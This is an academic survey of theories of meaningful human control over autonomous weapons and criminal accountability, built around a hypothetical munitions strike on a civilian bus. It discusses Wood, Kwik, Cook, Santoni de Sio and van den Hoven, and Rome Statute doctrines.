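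Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. He assumes that the people who develop and deploy the weapon are trying to obey the law, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. He adds that this is not a case for using these weapons, since other ethical and legal objections may still rule them out.

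The comparison with grenades is persuasive up to a point. A grenade is unpredictable for a few seconds within a small space, whereas the munitions in the bus case are unpredictable for two hours across 100 square kilometres, and it is also uncertain which object they will strike. Wood accepts that greater distance in space and time calls for more extensive precautions, but does not say when they are sufficient. The argument shows that a weapon nobody can recall could be under control. Whether these munitions were under control depends on what counts as "reasonably" foreseeing the results.

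Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses that control negligently. Likewise, a combatant who launches a weapon knowing that it may mistake bulldozers for tanks remains in control if it hits a bulldozer. This argument is useful for accountability because it means that an unintended strike is no evidence that nobody was in control.

It is harder to say whether an ignorant commander has meaningful control. Wood insists that users must be competent, because a weapon they do not understand may undermine their will instead of extending it. The person who fires into the air at least knows how guns work, but a commander who never learned that the software flags one civilian vehicle in fifty may lack the understanding that Wood requires for meaningful control. If responsibility depended on such control, ignorance would be a defence. The commander's duty to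 find out would rule out that defence, but that duty comes from the law of precautions, not from Wood's account of control.

### Extending a will or replacing it

Wood contrasts "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones. A combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, and sends a suitable weapon to do it, has extended their will. An analyst who approves whatever targets a program recommends has offloaded their will by letting the recommendations replace their own judgment.

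This reverses the ranking in Sharkey's scale. The person who approves every strike at level 3 may have no meaningful control, while the planner who releases a weapon at level 5 may have full control. Wood bases this on the order in which people and machines contribute. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits beforehand. A decision-support program gives its recommendation first, which influences everything the person thinks afterwards.

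This order does not always hold. A commander might let a program recommend the search area, accept the manufacturer's default settings and launch. The munitions would then carry out a plan the commander had hardly thought about. Conversely, an analyst may investigate a recommendation as a lead, or distrust it, as many participants did in the Israeli experiments. Wood accepts that design and training make a difference, and offers the distinction only as a first look.

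The distinction applies better to how a person uses a system than to types of system. This makes it more accurate but harder to prove in court, because the mission settings may be identical whether a commander thought hard about an area or just clicked "accept".

### Kwik's steps and Cook's three factors

Other writers have turned the general idea into tests that a military lawyer could apply. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) reviews official statements, reports and academic papers from 2013 to 2021 and arranges their common elements in order. The central figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon.

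1. Awareness: the Deployer learns how the weapon works, what the environment is like and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy might do to interfere.
2. Weaponeering: the Deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. Context control: the Deployer limits the weapon's settings, area and time, and may keep a live link to it.
4. Prediction: awareness and the limits together allow the Deployer to foresee the likely results.
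5. Accountability: the earlier steps provide grounds for holding the Deployer responsible.

Tighter limits can make up for poor awareness, so a commander who finds a weapon hard to understand should confine it to a smaller area. Kwik leaves open whether control requires a live link to the weapon, because the sources directly contradict each other.

Kwik offers the steps as a solution to the responsibility gap. The supposed gap arises because the programmer knows the weapon but is too remote from the strike, while the commander is close enough but can claim not to have foreseen it. Kwik replies that awareness and prediction give the Deployer the necessary knowledge, and that choosing the weapon and its limits causally connects the Deployer to the result.

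This works well against a Deployer who learned about the danger and launched anyway. But one who completed every step properly has probably done nothing wrong, and one who skipped the first step lacks the knowledge that step was meant to provide. Kwik partly addresses this by comparing the Deployer's limits with those a reasonable officer would have set. In the bus case, an investigator could use the steps to check whether the commander knew the error rate, considered a weapon with a live link, and had a reason for choosing such a large area.

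Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test with fewer parts. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would assess the time between the loss of direct control and the last possible strike, the area in which the weapon may strike, and its discernment, meaning how well it can tell targets and circumstances apart. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. The first three rows below follow Cook's own examples:

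| Weapon | Time | Area | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Almost unlimited | Depends on where soldiers lay it | Very low |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km, in air combat | Tracks a designated target |
| Planned unmanned submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially vast stretches of ocean | Unknown, presumably narrow targets |
| Munitions in the bus case | Two hours | 100 square km with civilian roads | Flags 95% of military and 2% of civilian vehicles |

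The landmine would probably fail Cook's test unless soldiers kept it away from civilians and removed it in time. The missile does far better, and the submarine hunter falls in between. Cook suggests that the submarine hunter could do better if it had to contact an operator regularly, or if its users narrowed its patrol area or targets.

The munitions in the bus case do poorly on area, and it is unclear whether their discernment makes up for it. Cook doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for passing, and acknowledges that states would exploit the grey area and that prosecutions could be difficult to sustain. In defence, Cook argues that proportionality is no more precise and that courts are used to balancing several factors.

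The factors also interact. The same level of discernment produced a civilian share of 29% on one set of roads and 2% on another. A reviewer who scores the software in a laboratory and the area separately on a map could miss this, so reviewers have to assess the two together for each mission.

### "Command" in place of "control"

Some writers would replace the word "control". *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) models an "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Responsible people would authorise a system's actions before deployment. They would prepare by working with the system in exercises and simulations, which could slow very fast decisions and speed up very slow ones so that people could follow them.

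The directive would help investigators prove who authorised what by giving them a document to examine. Devitt leaves its legal content for later work. The medical analogy also has a weakness, since patients make choices about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk, such as the passengers on the bus, who never agreed to it.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines. In this military practice, commanders set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the result. They argue that an enemy can jam the link that continuous control depends on, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

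Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well.

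That discretion is sensible for an ambulance, but in a munition it could defeat the purpose of setting limits. A munition allowed to cross its boundary at its discretion might follow a tank into a town because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. Control before launch is credible only if the important limits are fixed, even if the weapon has freedom within them.

Hepworth and colleagues also move the focus of accountability from the individual to the military unit. This suits state responsibility but helps much less in prosecuting an individual. Calling the machine a subordinate does not bring its strikes under command responsibility.

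### Reported attacks without an operator

The first section mentioned a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones in one test chose and killed targets with no human oversight. If the claim is true, the test is a real case of the kind Wood defends. But "no oversight" describes only the firing loop. Wood could say the drones were under control if people had confined them for a few minutes to a stretch of the front that civilians had left, but probably not if people had released them over an inhabited district. The unconfirmed claim does not establish which of these is closer to what happened.

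Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, but people may still have picked every target in the reported swarm attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine. The reported civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia, also in Ukraine, don't prove autonomy either, since a drone that a person steers by video can also kill the wrong people. Neither incident can be treated as an established autonomous killing, or used to test the view, without evidence that the drones selected their own targets and evidence of what limits people had set.

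### Areas change after launch

A limit that was sensible at launch can fail to protect civilians an hour later. If 90 of the 100 military vehicles leave the area before the munitions begin their search, and all 100 civilian vehicles stay, the software flags 9.5 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones on average. The civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from 2% to about 17%, even though the code, the boundary and the time limit have not changed.

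Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch proposal for a similar reason, since even a careful plan can be out of date by the time of an attack.

Defenders of control before launch can respond by proposing shorter missions. If the software assessed only 19 civilian vehicles during a mission instead of 190, it would flag 0.38 of them on average, and the chance of flagging at least one would fall from 98% to 32%. The commander's information would also be more recent. The time limit should therefore depend on how long that information is likely to stay reliable, which may be hours on an empty stretch of sea and only minutes on a public road.

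The view therefore still holds for some missions, but not for the bus case as described, because the commander relied on a boundary that any bus could cross in twelve minutes and kept the munitions active for ten times as long.

### Shared control can hide who failed

Spreading control over many people has advantages. Boulanin and colleagues recommend involving several people so that each can check the others. NATO's process also produces target lists, harm estimates and approvals, which help investigators reconstruct who did what. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of an autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

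However, a chain of decisions does not guarantee that anyone in it is at fault. The F-16 pilot trusts the staff who checked the target, and those staff trust the intelligence they received. If someone makes a wrong assumption early on, everyone after them may act reasonably by the standards of their own job and still, together, produce a reckless attack.

The bus case shows how this could happen. An intelligence analyst might know that 190 of the 200 vehicles are civilian, and the official who approved the munitions might know that the software flags 2% of civilian vehicles. Neither fact is alarming alone, and only someone who knows both can work out that 29% of the flagged vehicles will be civilian.

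Kwik's framework has an advantage over Ekelhof's here because it names a Deployer who has to bring this knowledge together before launch, though Kwik acknowledges that the Deployer still depends on earlier decisions about design and testing. If an armed force gives nobody the task of combining this knowledge, investigators could find an accurate traffic estimate, an accurate test report and a properly signed order, but nobody who knew how dangerous the mission was.

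## Control as a system's response to human reasons

Some philosophers hold that a weapon is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour depends in the right way on people's reasons for and against using force, and if at least one person understands the weapon well enough to answer for what it does. If nobody in the bus case knew how dangerous the mission was, these philosophers would say that the munitions were never under meaningful human control, even if every component worked and everyone did their own job carefully.

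Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out the best-known version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built it from a theory about when people are responsible for their own actions.

### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if they could have done something else, and guidance control if they direct their own behaviour, whether or not they had alternatives. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

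Suppose a learner driver turns right because they want to go right. The instructor has a second steering wheel, and would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go left. The learner could not have made the car go left, but still steered it and is responsible for the turn. This idea is attractive when thinking about weapons that nobody can recall because, on this view, a person can control something without being able to stop it.

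Guidance control has two conditions. Both concern the "mechanism" behind an act, meaning the process that led the person to do it:

- The mechanism must respond to reasons. It has to lead the person to recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. People with a severe fear of open spaces may fail this condition if they see that someone in the street needs help but cannot make themselves go outside.
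- The mechanism must be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and have good evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing fails this condition. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes it, and cannot blame the coin.

Responsiveness depends on what the mechanism would do across a range of situations. A driver who usually notices red lights but misses one still has a responsive mechanism, and is responsible for missing it. This avoids the problem with definitions of control that require success.

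### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the theory to machines in three steps.

1. They widen the mechanism. Some philosophers think that the process behind a decision can include tools as well as the brain. If so, an autonomous weapon can be part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, and the conditions apply to people and weapon together.
2. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition. The system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and somebody must be able to verify that it does.
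3. They turn ownership into the tracing condition. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer nearly win a Wimbledon final, leave the room, and return to see him win. But rain has stopped play, and you are seeing a replay of last year's final between the same players. Federer later wins this year's match. Your belief that he is this year's champion was true and justified, but you did not know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Likewise, a weapon tracks the presence of children only if it would register them when they are there and would not when they are absent. It must also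 change its behavior if their presence gives its users a reason to hold fire.

The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from one person's earlier choice to a chain of designers, officials and users.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires anyone to touch the weapon, watch it or be the last person to act before a strike. A programmer could satisfy the tracing condition years in advance. People can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under meaningful control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. By the same reasoning, a munition that cannot recognise a bus may be under meaningful control in an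 empty desert.

This account is close to the view that people can control a weapon through limits set before launch. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Roorda's conclusion that following procedures like NATO's is enough for control, because a commander can follow every step and still not understand the weapon.

### When a weapon meets its goal and ignores a reason

A strike can be under goal-directed control and still fail the tracking condition. Suppose the target profile in the bus case covers any large, hot, slow vehicle. The bus matches the profile, so the munition destroys the bus, and the control loop has worked as programmed. But the people who launched the munition had an overwhelming reason to spare a bus full of civilians, and the munition's behaviour did not depend on that reason.

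Good results in trials may not show whether a weapon tracks the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It sorted new photographs correctly as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies were not. A munition might do equally well in trials by detecting the muddy ground under every armoured vehicle. To test for tracking, engineers would have to put a bus on the same ground and see whether the munition held fire.

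A reason can also arise after launch. If a ceasefire began an hour into the mission, the commander would have a compelling reason to stop, but munitions without a radio link would keep striking vehicles. They could respond only to changes that their sensors could detect and that someone had programmed them to handle.

The software described earlier, which flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, is between these extremes. Those rates are roughly Nozick's conditions expressed as frequencies, because the software nearly always flags a vehicle if it is military and rarely does if it is civilian. It seems to track well for individual vehicles, but 29% of the vehicles it flags are civilian, a share that can't be calculated from the two rates alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking may need a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they do not set one.

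If their wide sense of "system" includes the commander and staff, a court can ask whether those people would have moved the search area if they had learned that 190 of the 200 vehicles were civilian. An armed force that would have launched anyway fails to track the reason to spare civilians, however good its software is.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but they do not specify whose. They would settle this case by case, looking at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances.

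In one hypothetical case, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. On this account, the weapon satisfies the tracking condition for meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee lawful conduct, and the commander is clearly culpable.

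That conclusion is sensible for a deliberate crime, but the same reasoning gives an odd result for carelessness. Two commanders might launch identical munitions that destroy the same bus. The first does not care about civilians, so the strike is consistent with the commander's reasons. The second wants to spare civilians but never asks about the error rate, so the munition fails to track the commander's reasons. If responsibility required tracking, the second commander could deny responsibility by arguing that the weapon was out of control.

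Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed arranging reasons on a scale from "proximal" to "distal", with the system following a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal, while the plan to get home safely is more distal. In their example, a self-driving car lets its owner take the wheel but takes control back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. In the bus case, the aim of sparing civilians would override the wish to destroy the vehicle in view. But people still have to decide which distal reasons belong on the scale, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree.

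### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act. For example, Alida carries an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it is not going to rain, Alida has no normative reason to carry the umbrella.

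Most writers on tracking have discussed intentions, plans and goals, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a powerful motivating reason, the craving, but cannot respond to the good reasons to stop, so the theory of guidance control treats addiction as a loss of control. If that theory is the justification for tracking, tracking should also concern normative reasons.

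On this reading, the munition that hits the bus fails to track under both commanders, since the passengers' lives counted against the strike whatever either commander wanted. This removes the odd difference between the commanders but creates another problem. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat moral reasons as "agent-neutral", meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The fact that passengers would die was a reason for the programmer, the official, the commander and the operator alike, so tracking it does not single out any of them as responsible.

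Veluwenkamp considers three responses to this problem. Supporters of the framework could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, though this would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the condition. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which is also the most useful for accountability. A weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties might respond to excellent reasons, but those reasons would not help identify who was responsible if it killed someone unjustly.

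Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that machines should sometimes act on their users' bad reasons. If a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they will lose their child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The objection is weaker for weapons, because the law already forbids many of the choices a user might make. It still applies to poor but lawful tactics, since few commanders would want a munition that refused to attack a tank because doing so would waste ammunition.

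### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main point is that even good reasons may not identify one best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a small pay rise for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually would not.

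Armed forces face such choices when they weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, because the two have no common unit. The stricter software setting described earlier flags about 3.4 fewer civilian vehicles per mission than the looser one but misses 1.5 more military vehicles. Many people would find that choice easy. It would be harder to judge a third setting that halved the remaining 0.38 civilian vehicles flagged per mission but let another armoured vehicle escape. If the balance of reasons favours neither setting, a designer cannot simply tell the software to follow it.

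Kozlovski argues that existing proposals do not solve this problem. Normative reasons can themselves fail to settle a choice. Setting moral boundaries on what a system considers leaves choices within those boundaries unsettled. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale could produce an answer if every reason had a numerical value, but someone would have to invent a unit for measuring reasons. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer facing soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer might reasonably negotiate with them or punish them, and it would be absurd to calculate a perfect response.

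Two other approaches might help, though Kozlovski leaves their development to future work. People could pick one precise interpretation of a vague standard, knowing that others were available. Or, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person could commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. Chang's idea suits accountability because a particular person makes the commitment. A commander who chooses the error rate can be questioned about that choice, whereas one who relies on the manufacturer's default may be acting on a value judgment they never made or even saw.

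This matters more for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Kozlovski distinguishes being open to blame, being able to explain a decision, and having made a decision that expresses one's own values. Knowing whether a decision rested on clearly bad reasons may be enough to decide whether someone is to blame. To explain the decision properly, a person would also need to know the trade-offs the system contained. The bus example doesn't raise this difficulty, because every relevant reason counted against striking the bus.

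### The thermostat

Wood argues against the tracking condition with an example. Suppose you set your office thermostat to 72°F, and a colleague with a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous comes to a meeting there. You have a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood thinks you still control the thermostat.

To answer the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic, Wood imagines a smarter one that learns to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to you. If you wear a thick sweater, it cools the room, which is bad for your colleague. Wood argues that you still have control, even if you can change the settings only early in the morning, but have failed in an obligation, perhaps because you forgot. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot respond to moral reasons can be under meaningful control. Wood adds that international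 law does not require weapons to track reasons or adapt to new moral information.

The best reply is that the thermostat is only part of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of it too, and do not require the machine to have any general moral understanding. You and the thermostat together could have responded to your colleague's illness, since you could have changed the setting that morning. Forgetting once does not show that this system was unresponsive, just as missing one red light does not show that a driver cannot respond to traffic signals.

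This reply saves the tracking condition but weakens one of the arguments that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw from it. They say that current robotic systems are likely to fail the condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. But if people can do that reasoning before launch, the machine's inability to do it does not by itself mean the condition fails. The condition depends on whether the people and the weapon together can respond to the reasons likely to arise during the mission, and they probably cannot if the weapon spends two hours above public roads with no radio link.

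The thermostat example also supports Veluwenkamp's proposal. You are responsible for your colleague's discomfort because you understood the thermostat and could have thought about the meeting. You therefore meet the tracing condition, which makes you responsible whether or not the thermostat tracked any human reasons.

### What a court could use

Tracing is the more useful condition for a court because it requires a person and specifies what that person must be able to understand. Training records, test reports and briefings can all serve as evidence. Suppose that the report showing that the software flags one civilian vehicle in fifty reached the official but went no further:

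| Person | In a position to understand the danger? | Aware that others may hold them responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Understands the software but not this mission | Perhaps not, if they assume that commanders decide on use |
| Official | Knows the error rate but not this search area | For the approval, yes |
| Commander | Knows the area, and could learn the error rate only from the report | Yes |
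| Operator | Probably knows neither | Perhaps only for carrying out the launch correctly |

Whether anybody satisfies the condition depends on how we read "in a position to understand". The commander probably satisfies it if he or she could have obtained the report with one telephone call, but perhaps nobody does if the report was secret or unintelligible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

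Van den Hoven's earlier work suggests how to close the gap. He argues that users of a complex system have a duty to check in advance that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether anyone can deactivate it, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained. An investigator could use the same list to find out what the general asked.

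The requirement that people appreciate their own responsibility is harder to apply in law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commander does not feel responsible for what it does. That is a good reason to train commanders, but a court that applied the requirement literally would favour the officer who cared least, so it would have to ask whether the commander should have recognised that responsibility. Tracing also requires only one suitable person and does not explain how to divide responsibility among several. A person can be in a position to understand a danger without knowing about it, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element separately.

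Tracking is harder to prove because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. If investigators had the munition's sensor data and an exact copy of its software, they could replay the attack, substitute other vehicles and see which changes altered the munition's behavior. They could not do this reliably if the software had kept learning and nobody had saved the version used in the attack. Even with a reliable replay, two experts could agree on everything the munition would have done and disagree about which reasons it should have tracked. Tracking therefore seems better suited to reviewing a weapon before use, when engineers have time to run such tests, than to putting a person on trial.

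### A score with a threshold

The scoring method in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, mentioned earlier, is meant to make tracking and tracing measurable. Its five scores, for understanding (*U*), prediction (*P*), override (*O*), time to intervene (*T*) and audit (*A*), each run from 0 to 1. The weighted total is:

Score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The threshold depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and on *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

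Threshold = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

With *R* set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. All eleven documented cyber operations fall short, scoring between 0.19 and 0.66. An imagined defensive system with a kill switch and regular reviews scores 0.91, which is enough for some mixed targets but not for wholly civilian ones.

The scoring rules are admirably open, but the formula does not measure tracking and tracing well. It counts understanding toward tracking, whereas the 2018 account places it under tracing. It scores tracing by the quality of the audit logs, so a weapon that nobody understood could still receive full marks for audit. It gives the most weight to override, which neither tracking nor tracing requires.

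The threshold is also difficult to justify. Nothing in the law of proportionality explains why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how easily someone can abort an attack. The ratio also assumes that advantage and harm share a common unit, which Kozlovski questions. The paper concedes that high scores can offset a low one. In its example, a system with perfect scores elsewhere but only 0.60 for override totals 0.88 and passes the 0.875 threshold, although the proportionality part of the formula calls for an override score of about 0.93. The paper therefore recommends also checking each score separately, but the total then adds little.

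Suppose someone applied the formula to the munitions in the bus case. With full marks for understanding and audit, half for prediction and none for override or time, the munitions would score 0.475. A bus is certainly civilian, so the threshold would be 0.98. But if a defence lawyer persuaded the court to base the threshold on the average flagged vehicle, which has a 29% chance of being civilian, it would fall to about 0.48, and the munitions would almost pass.

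As a test of the paper's scoring rules, three separate instances of a large language model rated all twelve cases from short summaries. Their ratings agreed closely, at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence that human experts would agree, since copies of one model are likely to judge in similar ways. The instances also rated every documented operation lower than the paper had, by 0.20 on average, and gave the imagined defensive system 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold it had originally cleared. The paper calls that system's pass its weakest claim.

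Disagreements of this size would matter because the paper proposes to give the score legal force. Under its draft treaty language, a state could avoid responsibility only by showing that its weapon had exceeded the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. The imagined system exceeded the 0.875 threshold by 0.035, and the model's ratings were about 0.1 lower than the paper's, so a state's defence could depend on who did the scoring.

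## What control means in the law of war crimes

International criminal courts use two legal tests of control. Judges apply the "control over the crime" test to decide which participants were principal perpetrators, and the "effective control" test to decide whether a superior is responsible for crimes committed by subordinates. Neither test sets a threshold score for control or measures control over a weapon. Under both, the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, which is usually the hardest part of a case about an autonomous weapon.

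### Control over the crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), treats people as principals if they commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains the test for joint perpetrators, which ICC judges developed in cases including those of two Congolese militia leaders, Thomas Lubanga and Germain Katanga. A prosecutor has to prove that:

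1. the defendant shared a plan or agreement with at least one other person;
2. carrying out the plan was "virtually certain" to lead to a crime;
3. the defendant's contribution was essential, so that the plan would have collapsed without it;
4. the defendant had the mental element of the crime and knew that the plan would result in it;
5. the defendant knew the facts that gave them this control.

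On this test, joint perpetrators control a crime because each could have prevented it by withdrawing. They can have that power before launch, so they can meet the test even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides an autonomous weapon's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. If all three act intentionally, they could be joint perpetrators.

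In the bus case, the programmer, the official, the commander and the operator may each have made an essential contribution, since the mission might not have happened if any one of them had not taken part. But their only common plan was to destroy armoured vehicles. They jointly controlled a crime only if that plan was virtually certain to lead to one and they knew it. Goal-directed control does not require this, which is why it covers many more people.

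The Yugoslavia tribunal, which the UN set up to try crimes from the wars of the 1990s, used a broader doctrine called joint criminal enterprise. Its extended form also holds members of a criminal plan responsible for foreseeable crimes that go beyond the plan. Some scholars hope to use this against people who deploy unpredictable weapons. Coco is unpersuaded, because the doctrine still requires a criminal plan, and somebody must have committed the further crime with the necessary state of mind. ICC judges do not use the doctrine.

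Acquaviva (2023), in *Crimes without Humanity?*, considers meaningful human control as a basis for attributing criminal responsibility. According to Gaeta and Bo's *Introduction* to the same journal issue, Acquaviva also discusses how far the idea can be linked to the ICC's theory of control. Any link would be limited, because the ICC's theory sorts the participants in a crime into principals and helpers and cannot establish that a strike was a crime.

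### Can a weapon be the means of committing a crime?

Someone who tricks a courier into delivering a bomb commits the crime through another person. The courier is an "innocent agent", and the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person whether or not that person is criminally responsible. ICC judges have also applied the idea to leaders who act through an organisation. Some writers therefore suggest that a commander could commit a crime through an autonomous weapon, with the weapon in the courier's place.

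Coco objects that a weapon, unlike the courier, is an actual instrument rather than a person used as one, so whoever uses it to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that this makes little practical difference, since the user is a principal either way.

A direct perpetrator must have performed the criminal act, though, and a defence lawyer might argue that the munition, not the user, attacked the bus. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues instead that whoever employs the weapon in an attack performs the act of attacking, even if an algorithm selects the target or the weapon fails. Similarly, someone who drops a bomb performs the attack even if a broken fin sends the bomb astray. Gaeta also notes that a US court convicted a driver whose Tesla killed two people in 2019 while running on Autopilot, although that driver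 had a duty to supervise the car throughout.

This is convincing, and it removes one supposed source of the responsibility gap. It also helps identify which user acted. Gaeta observes that the Rome Statute's phrase "directing attacks" seems to cover the whole process of deciding on an attack, while "launching" or "making" an attack seems limited to the use of violence. On that reading, the commander in the bus case directed an attack even though the operator launched the munitions.

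### Effective control over subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's rule on command responsibility, requires superiors to take all necessary and reasonable measures against their subordinates' crimes. Military commanders can be liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes, whereas civilian superiors must have known of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

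Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, takes the meaning of effective control from the 2016 trial judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The judges defined it as the "material ability" to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities. They listed ten signs of this ability, including the power to issue orders and see that troops obey them, to discipline or remove people, to withdraw forces, and to control communications and weapons. (Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, mainly because they disagreed with the trial judges about whether he had taken adequate measures.)

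### Miller's proposal

Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, suggests using this doctrine to define meaningful human control over weapons. Miller is a US Army lawyer, not the philosopher Seumas Miller mentioned earlier. Commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, he argues, and the law instead expects them to control the operation as a whole. Meaningful human control should therefore mean the control that a responsible commander needs. Designers would have to build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can:

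- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

The controls a commander needs depend on the mission. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. On a road far from any town, limits on time and area may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark places that the weapon must not strike. If the weapon cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the town itself, a person has to supervise it or approve its targets. The commander must also decide in advance whether it should stop attacking if the enemy jams its link to that person.

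The munitions in the bus case might meet this standard. The commander could set the area and the time, and could have learned the error rate if the test report was available. Whether anyone could investigate the strike depends on what the software recorded. But Miller's definition concerns the capacity for control, so a munition can meet it even if its user chooses a reckless search area.

Miller also expects the doctrine to secure accountability. A commander who failed to take the necessary measures to prevent a weapon's "inappropriate use of force" may be criminally liable. Miller thinks a weapon's failure can be truly unforeseeable only once. The commander is not liable for that first failure, but must investigate it and prevent a repetition.

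This is too optimistic about weapons that learn, which may fail in a new way each time. With a stable weapon, a commander may not be excused even for the first mistake, because a test report showing that the software flags one civilian vehicle in fifty is a warning before the first mission.

### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Spadaro argues that command responsibility cannot apply to the relationship between a person and a weapon, for three reasons.

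First, effective control is control over people. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and basic morality, and can deter them with the threat of punishment. A commander can reprogram or withdraw a munition, but can do much the same with other weapons, which are not considered subordinates. Spadaro quotes McFarland's goal-directed definition of control and treats it as different from the kind of control Article 28 requires.

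Second, a superior has a duty to repress crimes and refer them for prosecution, and nobody can carry out either duty with respect to a machine. Effective control means being able to carry out those duties, so a person who could never do so does not have effective control.

Third, a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime or was about to commit one. A machine cannot form intent, so it cannot commit a crime.

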